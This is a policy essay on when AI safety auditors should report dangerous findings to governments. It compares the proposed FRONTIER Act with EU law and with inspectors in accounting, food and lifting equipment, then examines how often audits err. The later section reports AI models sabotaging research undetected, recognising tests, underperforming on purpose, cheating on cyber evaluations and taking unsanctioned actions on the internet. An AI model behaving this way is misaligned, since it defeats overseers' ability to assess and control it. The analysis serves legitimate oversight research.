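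An IVO's duties have no exclusion for tests, and one would make little sense because an IVO gets much of its evidence from them. "New information" and "emergent model capabilities" both cover test results. If a model deceives its overseers in a test designed to elicit deception, the developer may have nothing to report, while the IVO may have seven days to tell the government that its last favourable finding no longer holds. This division of duties is sensible because an outside assessor, unlike an automatic incident rule, can judge whether a test result means the safeguards are inadequate, but it fails for companies that have no IVO.

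Members of the public, including a developer's staff, could also report critical safety incidents in confidence. The Under Secretary must review developers' reports and may review the public's. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations of the bill's rules. An engineer could use the public channel to report stolen weights, but it would have no category for a safeguard that had stopped working and not yet led to an incident.

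### The European rule for certifiers

Under the EU's AI Act, an assessor's decision about a certificate triggers the duty to report. Article 45 requires a notified body, an officially designated independent assessor, to inform the authority that supervises it of any certificate it refuses, restricts, suspends or withdraws. The duty covers certificates for a high-risk system's technical documentation and approvals of the provider's quality management system. Of the sensitive uses the Act lists, only biometric systems may need assessment by a notified body.

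A decision is easy to identify because the certifier either issued the certificate or did not. Nobody has to estimate a probability or decide whether danger is close. But the notice reveals little about urgency. Incomplete documentation and a dangerous product would lead to the same kind of notice, and Article 45 sets no deadline in days for either.

Article 44 also allows a long wait before the duty arises. When a certifier finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the provider corrects the problem within an appropriate period set by the certifier. If the provider does so, the certifier makes no decision against the certificate and has nothing to notify under this heading. The rule therefore leads mainly to reports of deficiencies that remain uncorrected. This may be good enough for a biometric system with an unacceptable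 error rate, but if a model could help with a weapon, the authorities would most want to know during the correction period.

The notice also goes to a different recipient, the authority that oversees certifiers, while a separate authority may be responsible for removing dangerous systems from the market. Certifiers must also tell one another about the certificates they have refused, suspended or withdrawn, which makes it harder for a rejected provider to hide the rejection from another certifier. The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent requirement, although the Under Secretary would see every IVO's reports.

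None of this applies to general-purpose models as such. For those, a scientific panel of independent experts may send the EU's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level, even if no incident has occurred. The panel has no duty to send an alert, and it does not audit developers on a regular schedule as an IVO would.

### The triggers by type

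Sorted by the kind of finding, the main duties look like this. The FRONTIER Act's are proposals, and the others come from enacted laws.

| Finding | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | IVO to the Under Secretary and the developer, if the capability overturns a favourable finding (FRONTIER Act) | 7 days from the determination |
| Failed safeguard | IVO to the same recipients, on the same condition (FRONTIER Act) | 7 days; otherwise the next regular report |
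| Breach of the framework | Developer to the state, by passing on the auditor's report (Illinois) | 30 days from receiving it |
| Uncorrected deficiency | Certifier to its supervising authority, when it suspends or withdraws a certificate (EU) | None in days |
| Uncorrected deficiency | IVO to the Under Secretary and the developer, if the developer's earlier assurances prove untrue (FRONTIER Act) | 7 days from the determination |
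| Imminent catastrophic risk | IVO to the Secretary of Commerce (FRONTIER Act) | 72 hours from the determination |
| Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Developer to a law enforcement agency (FRONTIER Act), or to an appropriate authority (state laws) | 24 hours |

Under the enacted laws, an outside body's finding leads to a report only if it concerns a breach of the framework or a decision on a certificate. A dangerous capability or a failed safeguard is more direct evidence of danger, but finding one leads to an auditor's report only under the pending bill. Even under that bill, a dangerous capability leads to a report only if it changes the IVO's view of whether the company's precautions are adequate.

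### The dispute over imminence

The sponsors made imminence the condition for both the mandatory referral and the emergency order. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is already defined as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Read literally, the condition is met as soon as such a risk exists, however distant the harm. The broken filter in the example would qualify on 24 April, and so would almost any serious failure of mitigation in a dangerous model. In ordinary English, "imminent" means about to happen, and on that reading the filter would qualify only if there were signs that somebody was preparing to exploit it.

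Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the independent verification model, appears to read the condition in the narrower way. It welcomed the bill but asked, as its one priority change, for "a fuller range of tools to act upstream", so that the government could push companies to close known gaps early "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Its statement does not list the tools.

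There is a good case for waiting. A referral asks the Secretary to consider stopping a product on which many people and businesses may depend. The finding behind it rests on a judgement that the model's expected benefits do not outweigh its catastrophic risk, and competent assessors could disagree about that. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, praises the bill for licensing assessors instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. That flexibility is useful when methods change every few months, but it also means a company may have no fixed standard to cite when it disputes a finding. A demanding condition protects the company from losing its product over a disagreement between experts. It also keeps referrals rare, which gives the Secretary a reason to treat each one as urgent.

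The government would also stay informed during the wait, because the Under Secretary would already have the regular and supplemental reports, which do not require imminence. The dispute is therefore mostly about what officials may do after they receive a bad report.

Fathom is right that the July text leaves a gap here. Officials could order another assessment, and the Attorney General could seek penalties and an injunction if the developer broke its framework or ignored its paperwork. But a company could follow a weak framework, answer every assessment on time and still leave a serious weakness open for a year. Unless the Under Secretary's regulations filled the gap, the government would have few ways to force a repair until the risk became imminent, at which point it could shut the model down. The Leadership Now Project, a business group, would apparently let the government act sooner.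 Lau and colleagues say its roadmap calls for government authority to halt the deployment of "catastrophically risky" models, and their description doesn't mention imminence.

Under the narrow reading, auditors would also have to judge something they cannot observe. An IVO can establish that a filter fails, how reliably it fails and how many people have access to the model, but it generally cannot know whether a group intends to exploit the failure. If "imminent" depends on an attacker's plans, an IVO could almost never make the determination, except perhaps when the developer's records showed somebody already trying, by which point the warning would be of limited use.

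A better test here too would be whether catastrophic harm could occur before the correction is in place, the same test that separates reportable failures from ordinary ones. In the example, the gap in the filter is open to any user on 24 April, and the government will not know whether the repair is adequate until 22 May. The IVO should refer the matter at once unless the developer closes the gap or restricts the model first. If the same weakness affected only a version that a dozen vetted employees could use, the supplemental report would normally be enough. An auditor can apply this test using facts about the model, its users and the repair schedule.

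Earlier referrals would be easier to justify if the Secretary could respond with something milder than a suspension, such as an order to repair the filter by a fixed date. The emergency power allows partial restrictions, but only after a finding or preliminary determination of imminent risk. European law already has intermediate powers that don't require the harm to be imminent. When a national authority finds that a high-risk system breaks the rules, it must require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days. For general-purpose models, the European Commission may ask a provider to reduce a risk once an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk.

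## How inspectors in other industries must report failures

The FRONTIER Act's IVOs would be a new kind of inspector, but laws in other fields have long required outside inspectors to warn the government in certain cases. These duties apply to accountants who audit US public companies, certifiers of food exported to the United States, examiners of lifting equipment in Britain and certifiers of medical devices in the EU. Like AI auditors, these inspectors are usually paid by the company they inspect.

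The four duties differ most in how soon the authority learns of a problem. Food certifiers and equipment examiners must report a serious danger at once, while company auditors and medical-device certifiers normally let the company try to correct the problem first.

| Inspector | Finding that triggers a report | How sure the inspector must be | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company auditor | An illegal act with a material effect on the accounts, which the company has not corrected | The act is "likely" to have occurred | One business day for the company, then one more for the auditor if the company does not report | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |
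| US-accredited food certifier | A condition that endangers public health | The condition "could cause or contribute to" a serious risk | Immediately | Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then the audited firm |
| British lifting-equipment examiner | A defect with an existing or imminent risk of serious personal injury | The examiner holds that opinion | As soon as is practicable | The workplace-safety authority, as well as the employer |
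| EU medical-device certifier | The certifier's own decision to refuse, restrict, suspend or withdraw a certificate | The certifier has made the decision | None in days | An EU database |

### Company auditors go to the board first

Congress added Section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act in 1995, and it is now in *Title 15* of the U.S. Code. An accounting firm's duty under Section 10A starts when, while auditing a company, it comes across information indicating that an illegal act has occurred or may have occurred. Any breach of a law or regulation counts, so the duty covers bribery and illegal dumping as well as false accounts.

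The auditor must first determine whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred. If so, the auditor must work out the possible effect on the accounts, including fines and damages, and inform management as soon as practicable. The auditor must also make sure the board's audit committee knows, unless the act is clearly inconsequential. Up to this point, Section 10A does not require anyone to tell the government.

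That changes if the auditor concludes that the act has a material effect on the accounts, that neither management nor the board has taken timely and appropriate action, and that it will probably have to resign or depart from its standard audit report as a result. The auditor then reports these conclusions to the board, which has one business day to notify the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice. If the copy does not arrive in time, the auditor has one more business day to send the SEC its own report, even if it resigns.

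Suppose an auditor finds that a company has probably recorded sales that never took place. If the directors promptly correct the accounts, the SEC receives no Section 10A report. If they refuse, and the auditor reports formally to the board on a Monday, the SEC should hear from the company by Tuesday or from the auditor by Wednesday. The stage before the formal report has no fixed length, because the auditor judges what counts as timely action.

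The auditor needs to meet only the "likely" standard at every stage, and the later conditions concern how serious the act is and what the company has done about it. It would be sensible for an AI rule to keep the standard constant too. If auditors needed stronger proof before going to the government, a company could delay a report by disputing the evidence instead of fixing the problem.

Congress also protected auditors from private lawsuits over the findings in reports they make to the SEC under this procedure, and it allowed the SEC to fine auditors that wilfully fail to make such a report.

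### Few reports reach the SEC

*Securities Exchange Act* (2003), by the congressional audit office now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), counted 29 reports to the SEC between 1996, when the duty began, and 15 May 2003. Only six of them arrived before mid-December 1999. The pace has stayed low, averaging about five a year over 29 years according to the SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission "Rule 10A-1"*, which refers to the law's "high reporting threshold".

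Representatives of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants told GAO that the number of reports is low because managers or directors usually act in time once an auditor raises an illegal act, so the conditions for a report are seldom met. The SEC also considers that the duty gives auditors more leverage to make management correct illegal acts. If the threat of a report is usually enough to make management act, a low number of reports is a sign that the duty works. However, the institute had not studied whether this was the case, and its members had an interest in the answer.

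Some auditors stayed silent. By May 2003 the SEC had brought seven actions against auditors for failing to report likely illegal acts, about one for every four reports it had received. Six had settled, five with suspensions of one to ten years from practising before the SEC. The SEC could act only on the failures it discovered, so the true number of failures was probably higher.

The SEC also found most accounting problems without auditors' reports. It handled about 600 enforcement cases in its latest fiscal year, and nearly 140 (roughly 23%) involved accounting or auditing. Many of those cases would not have met the conditions of Section 10A, but the auditors' few reports were still clearly a minor source of leads.

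The outcomes of the 29 reports do not show how often auditors were wrong. The SEC had taken action against eight of the companies and was still investigating ten. It had closed the other 11 cases without formal action, but GAO lists reasons for closure other than a mistaken report. Some companies had stopped trading publicly or gone out of business, and others had fixed the problem to the SEC's satisfaction.

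To judge whether correction was working, a regulator would need to count all the illegal acts that auditors raised with boards, including those never reported to the government. An AI law that let developers correct problems first could require auditors to submit this count every year, without naming the companies. Otherwise, officials who received few reports could not tell whether developers had fixed problems promptly or auditors had failed to raise them.

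The SEC also required a company to file a public notice within five business days if its auditor resigned or was dismissed. The notice had to disclose any recent disagreements over accounting or the scope of the audit. SEC staff reviewed these notices partly to find cases where someone should have made a Section 10A report but hadn't. They received about 2,800 notices in fiscal 2002, roughly half of them because the accounting firm Arthur Andersen had stopped auditing public companies. A similar requirement would help with AI audits, since a developer that dismissed its auditor after seeing an unfavorable draft report would at least have to explain the change.

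### Food certifiers and equipment examiners report at once

US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, set rules for certifiers that audit foreign food businesses under an FDA accreditation programme. If a certifier discovers a condition that could cause or contribute to a serious risk to public health, it must notify the FDA immediately. The notice needs to identify only the firm, the facility and the condition. The certifier tells the firm immediately afterwards, or at the same time where that is feasible and reliable.

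This test requires little certainty. Sewage leaking beside a line that packs salad would qualify before any laboratory result arrived, even if the certifier had not found contaminated food or shown that anybody would probably fall ill. The word "serious" excludes most trivial findings, such as a missing signature in a cleaning log. Without that limit, the authority could receive more reports than it can handle, which is a common complaint about banks' reports of suspicious transactions.

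Less urgent findings go in a report that the certifier sends the FDA within 45 days of completing a certification audit, whether or not it issues a certificate. Under draft FDA guidance, an audit is complete only when the certifier has considered all the information, which may include checking that a correction worked. The routine report can therefore arrive long after the visit, but the certifier cannot delay notice of a serious risk until then. The certifier must also notify the FDA immediately when it suspends or withdraws a certificate, and give the reason.

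The certifier has a good reason of its own to report. If the food or facility it certified is linked to an outbreak of serious illness, the FDA must withdraw its accreditation, unless an investigation finds that the certifier met the requirements for issuing the certificate. The rules also allow a certifier to verify that a correction works, but not to help the firm choose it. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, an IVO would recommend corrections and later judge whether the developer's response was adequate, so it could be assessing its own advice.

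British examiners of cranes, lifts and forklift trucks have a similar duty under regulation 10 of the Lifting Operations and Lifting Equipment Regulations 1998 (LOLER). An examiner must tell the employer "forthwith" about any defect that the examiner thinks is or could become a danger to people. If the examiner thinks the defect involves an existing or imminent risk of serious personal injury, the examiner must also send a copy of the examination report to the enforcing authority as soon as is practicable. The regulation makes no exception for defects that the employer repairs at once.

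Once the examiner notifies the employer of a dangerous defect, LOLER also bars the employer from using the equipment until it is repaired, even if no official has acted. If the defect is not yet dangerous but could become so, the employer may keep using the equipment until a date the examiner specifies. The FRONTIER Act has no such automatic stop, so a model could stay in use while the Secretary of Commerce considered a referral.

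British practice also helps with the dispute over the word "imminent". According to HSM's *Reminder to report serious defects*, a trade-press article, the duty applies when equipment could fail and seriously injure someone if used again in its current condition. The article's examples include structural damage to a forklift's mast and excessive wear on its forks. The examiner doesn't have to predict when the truck will next lift a load or who will be standing underneath. An AI auditor could apply the same reading to a broken filter by asking what could happen if people kept using the model as it is.

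It is hard to tell from published figures how many defects examiners report. Assurity Consulting's *Regulatory review* (2025) counted about 60 enforcement notices under LOLER in the first nine months or so of 2025, 16% of which were immediate prohibitions. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace-safety regulator, issued these notices, and some may have followed its own inspections rather than examiners' reports. IPE's *CFTS importance of reporting* (2025) describes how the body that accredits forklift examiners reminded them of their duty to report in February 2025, more than 25 years after Parliament received the regulations. The reminder is only weak evidence of under-reporting. The HSE has since asked the industry whether LOLER remains proportionate, as part of a government effort to cut regulatory burdens.

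Both regimes leave gaps because they tie the duty to a particular type of inspection. The FDA programme is voluntary for foreign food businesses, and according to the FDA's draft guidance, the same certifier has no duty under this rule to report a serious risk it finds in an audit outside the programme. A firm that fears a report can therefore choose an ordinary private audit, unless it needs the FDA certificate. In Britain, only a "thorough examination" can lead to a report to the authority. An inspector who finds the same cracked mast during a lighter inspection under the same regulations need only tell the employer.

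Lawmakers could narrow the similar gap in the FRONTIER Act between IVOs and compliance auditors by copying one part of the food rule. The duty to report a serious risk also covers consultative audits, which firms commission for internal use and whose full reports do not go to the FDA automatically. Under an equivalent AI rule, a developer could keep the details of a practice audit private, but the auditor would still have to report a grave danger found during it.

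### Medical-device certifiers report their decisions

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires an independent certifier, again called a notified body, to assess most devices that carry more than a low risk. Under Article 56, as under the later AI Act, the certifier sets a deadline for correcting a problem and restricts, suspends or withdraws the certificate only if the manufacturer misses it. The certifier must record these decisions, and any refusal to issue a certificate, in a European database called Eudamed, where the public can see them.

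As with the AI Act's rule, a dangerous fault that the manufacturer corrects in time never appears in the database. But manufacturers must separately report serious incidents and safety-related corrections to devices on the market, so it is less dangerous that the certifier does not report the fault. The database was years late, and using it for certificates became compulsory only in May 2026.

Article 53 also requires a certifier to inform the other certifiers through the database if a manufacturer withdraws its application before the certifier decides. The manufacturer must disclose earlier withdrawals and refusals when it applies elsewhere. A similar rule would be useful for cancelled AI audits, where the auditor may have serious doubts but no finding to report. The auditor could report the withdrawal without accusing the company of anything, and the next auditor would know to ask what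 happened.

### Which dangers can wait for a correction

Letting the company act first works best when the harm develops slowly or can be repaired later. A company can restate false accounts, and a court can order it to compensate investors, though often only in part. Keeping the problem private at first also protects a company whose share price might collapse over a suspicion that proves wrong. Even after a report, the SEC limits that damage by keeping Section 10A reports confidential for as long as its own investigative records.

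This approach also depends on somebody in the company being willing to correct the problem. In a fraud, the managers whom the auditor informs may have committed it, and the warning gives them time to hide evidence. Section 10A addresses this by sending the matter to the board, which helps only if the directors are independent of the managers. An AI auditor would face the same difficulty if senior executives had knowingly released a model with a broken safeguard to meet a launch date.

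Immediate reporting is better when outsiders could suffer serious harm before the company finishes its repair, or when the repair would leave part of the danger in place. A food factory can clean its equipment in an afternoon, but contaminated packets may already be in shops, and the authority may need to block imports or warn the public. Likewise, a developer can fix a filter within hours, but if a user has already obtained instructions for growing a pathogen, the developer cannot take them back. Officials may still want to know who used the gap before the developer closed it.

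Reporting a problem immediately need not delay the repair. The food certifier notifies the firm right after notifying the FDA, and the equipment examiner must tell the employer without delay. The drawback is that officials receive some reports about problems that the company would have fixed anyway or that turn out not to exist.

When the government would learn of the broken filter in the earlier example, if at all, depends on the rule. The testers first got past the filter on 10 April and had confirmed the failure by 24 April. Under a rule like the one for food, the government would probably learn of the failure on 10 April, because the gap could already contribute to serious harm. Under the British rule, it would learn of it once the auditor formed an opinion that the risk was serious, by 24 April at the latest, and the developer would have to stop offering the model until the filter was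 repaired. Under a rule modelled on Section 10A, the auditor would report the finding to the developer's management and board, and the government would not be told if they repaired the filter promptly. Under the medical-device approach, the certifier would report only if the filter was still broken when the correction period ended.

An AI law should follow the food and lifting rules when a model is widely available and can currently be misused to cause a catastrophe. It should let the developer correct the problem first when a framework is too weak for future models, or when a control is broken on a system that cannot cause mass harm. The FRONTIER Act's supplemental report falls between these two approaches, because the government and the developer receive it at the same time, but up to seven days after the IVO reaches its conclusion.

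Section 10A's last stage could be useful even when the danger is too urgent for the earlier stages. An AI law could give the developer one business day to report a grave finding to the government itself, and require the auditor to report it the next day if the auditor has not received a copy of the developer's report. The developer could describe its repair in the same report, and the government would hear of the danger at most a day or two later. The rule would also suit the compliance auditors of smaller developers.

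### Mandatory reports and voluntary channels

Inspectors' reports are only one way authorities learn of danger. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines US reporting systems in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It compares them on seven features, including who reports, whether the law requires them to, and how close to actual harm an event must come to be reportable.

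Wei and Heim's classification helps explain why AI incident laws miss bad audit results. They distinguish a hazard, a dangerous condition in a system, from an incident, an event that caused harm or could have. A filter that fails in an auditor's test is a hazard. If somebody then gets weapons advice through the gap but never uses it, that is a near miss, which they count as an incident. The four inspectors' duties do not depend on an incident, so those duties are a closer model for AI audits than most incident reporting.

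Wei and Heim consider both mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels, and warn mainly about combining two purposes in one system: helping an industry learn from its mistakes and holding companies responsible. Few systems do both well, because people will not volunteer their errors to an agency that may fine them for doing so. They suggest that a government with both aims may need separate systems, such as a voluntary one for sharing safety information and another that can lead to regulatory audits.

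For AI audits, this supports mandatory reporting of grave findings only, with a separate voluntary channel for less serious ones. An auditor who noticed that several developers' filters failed in the same way could share the pattern there without accusing any of them. The body receiving these voluntary reports should have no power to punish, as in confidential aviation reporting. But the voluntary channel would be a poor substitute for mandatory reporting, because companies with serious failures to hide would have little reason to use it.

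Wei and Heim also see value in collecting reports from several groups, because each may know something the others do not. They cite research estimating that the Federal Aviation Administration's systems captured 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife in the US. Staff of the agency's air traffic organisation supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added details to another 7% that other sources had also submitted. The agency runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different kinds of aviation worker. An AI regulator would also benefit from hearing from developers' engineers and the companies that build on their models, as well as from auditors.

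### Where the comparison with AI fails

The older duties rely on standards that AI auditors lack. A food certifier works from detailed federal regulations, and a forklift examiner can measure how much metal a fork has lost and compare it with a known limit. An AI auditor can measure how often a filter fails, but there is no settled figure for how high a failure rate must be to be dangerous.

Food certifiers can apply a phrase as loose as "could cause or contribute to a serious risk" because they know which bacteria make people ill and how they spread. In an AI law, the same phrase could cover almost any capable model, since most could conceivably contribute to serious harm. The law would have to tie the phrase to specific findings, such as a dangerous capability that the public can reach because a safeguard failed.

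The British test of the examiner's "opinion" has a similar weakness when applied to AI. It works because engineers are familiar with metal fatigue and worn cables and have seen what happens when they are ignored. This experience corrects bad judgement over time. AI auditors have no comparable history of catastrophes and near misses to check their opinions against.

Both a missed report and a mistaken one could also do far more harm with AI than in a warehouse. A cracked mast endangers the people near one truck, and taking that truck out of service delays one employer's work. A flaw in a leading AI model may be accessible to millions of users at once, and an automatic stop would cut off all of them, including hospitals and other businesses that depend on the model. However, a developer that runs the model on its own servers can repair it for every user at the same time, which no crane manufacturer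 can do.

Section 10A's threshold would also be a poor one to copy unchanged because there are so few AI developers. If its roughly five reports a year came from 5,000 public companies, the same rate among ten large AI developers would produce one report a century. This is not a forecast, because developers may well have serious safety failures more often than public companies commit material illegal acts that they refuse to correct. But a threshold this high could leave an AI regulator with no reports for decades, and unable to tell from their absence alone whether the duty was working.

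## How often an AI safety audit is likely to be wrong

A duty to report at once, like the one food certifiers have, works well only if the reported findings are usually right. An audit can find a danger that does not exist (a false positive), which can lead to a mistaken report, or miss a real danger (a false negative), which then goes unreported.

Sensitivity is the share of dangerous systems that an audit identifies as dangerous, and specificity is the share of safe systems that it clears. The chance that an alarm is correct depends on both figures and on the base rate, which is the share of audited systems that are dangerous. Suppose auditors examine 1,000 systems, of which 10 are dangerous, and both sensitivity and specificity are 90%. The auditors catch 9 of the dangerous systems but also raise false alarms about 99 of the 990 safe ones, so only 9 of their 108 alarms, about 8%, are correct.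 If half the systems were dangerous, 90% of the alarms would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity.

### The closest measurement so far

Nobody has measured how often AI safety audits as a whole are wrong. To do so, researchers would need to know which audited systems were really dangerous, and usually nobody does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the field of AI auditing as "still immature".

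One experiment avoided the problem by using deliberate faults. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), a researcher carried out ten small AI safety projects honestly and then produced 12 sabotaged versions, each meant to reach a wrong conclusion. Twenty-five auditors examined the project records one at a time, with 90 minutes of working time to judge whether each project was sabotaged. They could use AI assistants and rerun the experiments. Together they completed 104 audits.

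The auditors' judgements were not significantly better than guessing. If they had raised the alarm whenever sabotage seemed at least 54% likely, they would have caught 51% of the sabotaged cases and wrongly accused 31% of the honest ones. With a cut-off of 30%, they would have caught 82% but wrongly accused 73%.

About half of the cases in the experiment were sabotaged, and the auditors knew to expect this. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if only 1% of projects were sabotaged, about 1.6% of the alarms would be correct. In 1,000 projects, auditors would raise more than 300 alarms, of which roughly five would be correct.

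These figures are probably too pessimistic for an ordinary safety audit. A real audit takes weeks or months, and a developer with a broken filter has usually not hidden the fault on purpose. In the experiment, the saboteur was an expert who knew the honest result and was trying to deceive the auditors. The experiment is a better guide to cases where a company, or an AI system doing its research, conceals something.

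It also describes a project in which four of five auditors fully identified one major act of sabotage, but none found the other two. An auditor who finds one serious failure should therefore not assume that the rest of the system is sound. The average score was 22% for one auditor and 34% for two, with half credit for a partial diagnosis. The score for two counts the better of their answers, which assumes that somebody could tell which answers were right.

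### Chance and grading

An AI model's results can vary between attempts at the same task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed one simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts and another in 3 of 10. A tester who tried the second attack once would have had a 70% chance of seeing the model fail. Five attempts, the number AISI averages for recent models in its shorter hacking exercises, would still leave a 17% chance of seeing no success.

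Rare misbehaviour is even easier to miss. In a July 2026 exercise in which AISI tested seven models, AI agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. If every run had the same 8% chance of such action, an auditor who made five runs would miss it about 65% of the time, and would need about 35 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. One model accounted for most of the incidents, so an auditor testing any of the others would probably need more runs.

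When a score is close to a pass mark, chance can decide whether a model passes. *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic's Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (ProPakistani, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4% on AISI's expert-level hacking tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a gap that AISI considered within the margin of error. A rule that treated a score of 70% or more as dangerous would fail GPT-5.5 and pass Mythos Preview, even though the test had not shown a real difference between them. AISI has also published a figure of 73% for Mythos Preview on expert-level tasks, so the same model could pass or fail.

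Many tests also need someone to judge the model's answers. If a model responds to a harmful request with a vague outline, a grader has to decide whether the outline would really help. Testers often give this job to another AI model, which makes mistakes of its own. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares an automated grader with human labels on 600 responses and breaks down its errors by subject and by the model under test. The breakdown is useful because a grader that is accurate on average could still be too harsh on one developer's model and too lenient on another's. With a stricter definition of a harmful answer, graders raise fewer false alarms but miss more real failures.

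### Tests that draw out too little

A test may underestimate what a model can do, which can make a dangerous model look safe. One common cause is a limit on how much compute the model can use. AISI found that raising this limit for an AI agent changes its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve.

In its harder hacking exercises, AISI capped runs at 50 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes. GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, needed a median of 73.1 million to break into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The two kinds of test differ, but a cap of 50 million on Zero Energy would have ended at least half of the successful runs before they succeeded. AISI stressed that even the actual results show the models' minimum capabilities, according to Engadget's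 *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, and better supporting software or a human directing the model could improve them.

The choice of test can also hide a capability. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into Zero Energy, so an auditor who used only that test might have considered the model harmless. But *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, an outside evaluator that worked with OpenAI, reports that Sol solved 34 of the 226 challenges in FrontierCyber, a test based on real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86.

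### Models that recognise a test

When a model recognises a test, it may behave better than usual or perform worse than it can. Either would lead an auditor to miss a danger. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment in which an AI agent inside a sealed test environment worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator, despite some countermeasures. That alone does not mean the agent changed its behaviour. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says it is unclear how reliably future systems will be able to recognise a well-designed test.

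Auditors can detect some deliberate underperformance. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) describes a statistical check for unusual patterns in a model's answers, with a cut-off that wrongly flags 10% of genuine models. At that setting, the check caught 80% to 100% of the runs in which a model underperformed selectively, but 18%, 20% and 70% of the runs with uniform underperformance in the three versions of the experiment. A model that does somewhat worse on everything looks much like a weaker model. These detection rates are rough because each rests on only 10 or 11 runs.

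Cheating can instead cause a false alarm, because a model that finds the answer to a challenge without solving it may score well without having the skill being tested. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An auditor who discovers cheating should discount the score, but may need to report the cheating as a separate concern.

### Mistakes in the test setup

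AISI disclosed a setup error of its own in December 2026. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test in which models had to take control of the research section of a well-protected network, with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. However, a misconfigured router let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI's explanation that the models unintentionally started from "a position of assumed compromise", though they still had no login credentials.

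The error made the models look more capable than they had proved to be, because it let them skip a stage of the attack. It does not invalidate the rest of the result, since the models still had to get from there to full control without help. It matters less for comparing models if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start and still failed. AISI plans to test starts both outside and inside the network in the next version. An auditor who finds such an error after reporting to the government should likewise correct the report promptly and explain which conclusions still hold.

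AISI's mistake was one of at least two that year. In July, a misconfiguration at Irregular gave OpenAI's models access to the public internet during a test, and they exploited a real domain, according to the news site CyberScoop. Unplanned internet access can inflate a score if a model finds help online, but it can also expose behaviour that a sealed test would have missed.

Setup errors can also make a model look safer than it is. A broken tool or a missing permission may stop a capable model from completing a task. These errors are probably harder to catch, because testers have less reason to search for a mistake when the result is reassuring.

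A test can also be accurate but applied to the wrong system. In one form of the abstraction error that Brundage and colleagues describe, an auditor establishes that a company's main product is well controlled but doesn't examine a riskier internal model.

### Why failing a test is not the same as being dangerous

Even a correct result measures only what happened under the test conditions. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for Zero Energy, and the network had automated protection but no security team to respond to an intrusion. It was also small and had none of the cloud services that most organisations use. A real attacker would have to get past the developer's safeguards and monitoring, and then avoid the victim's defenders.

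Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped to review the network's design, warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But according to Help Net Security, he also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks on their own. The test was therefore good evidence that some organisations are in danger, though it gave little indication of how many.

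The gap between a test and real harm can be wider in biology, where a person has to carry out the work by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Leading AI models were already outperforming experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, and the trial examined whether that ability would help beginners in a real laboratory.

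The participants worked for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

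Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that chance could easily produce. An auditor who had reported these models as a serious danger based on written tests alone would probably have overstated the immediate risk from beginners.

Other results suggest some benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The difference was just short of statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

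The trial had low sensitivity. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the actual rates were far lower. Hong and colleagues estimate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. They warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

The trial ended in August 2025 and tested the models of that summer. Models have improved greatly since then, and people have become better at using them. For a biological finding about a model released in late 2026, the trial's results are a reason to ask whether the auditor has evidence about what people can do with the model, but not a reason to dismiss the finding.

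### How much confidence an audit allows

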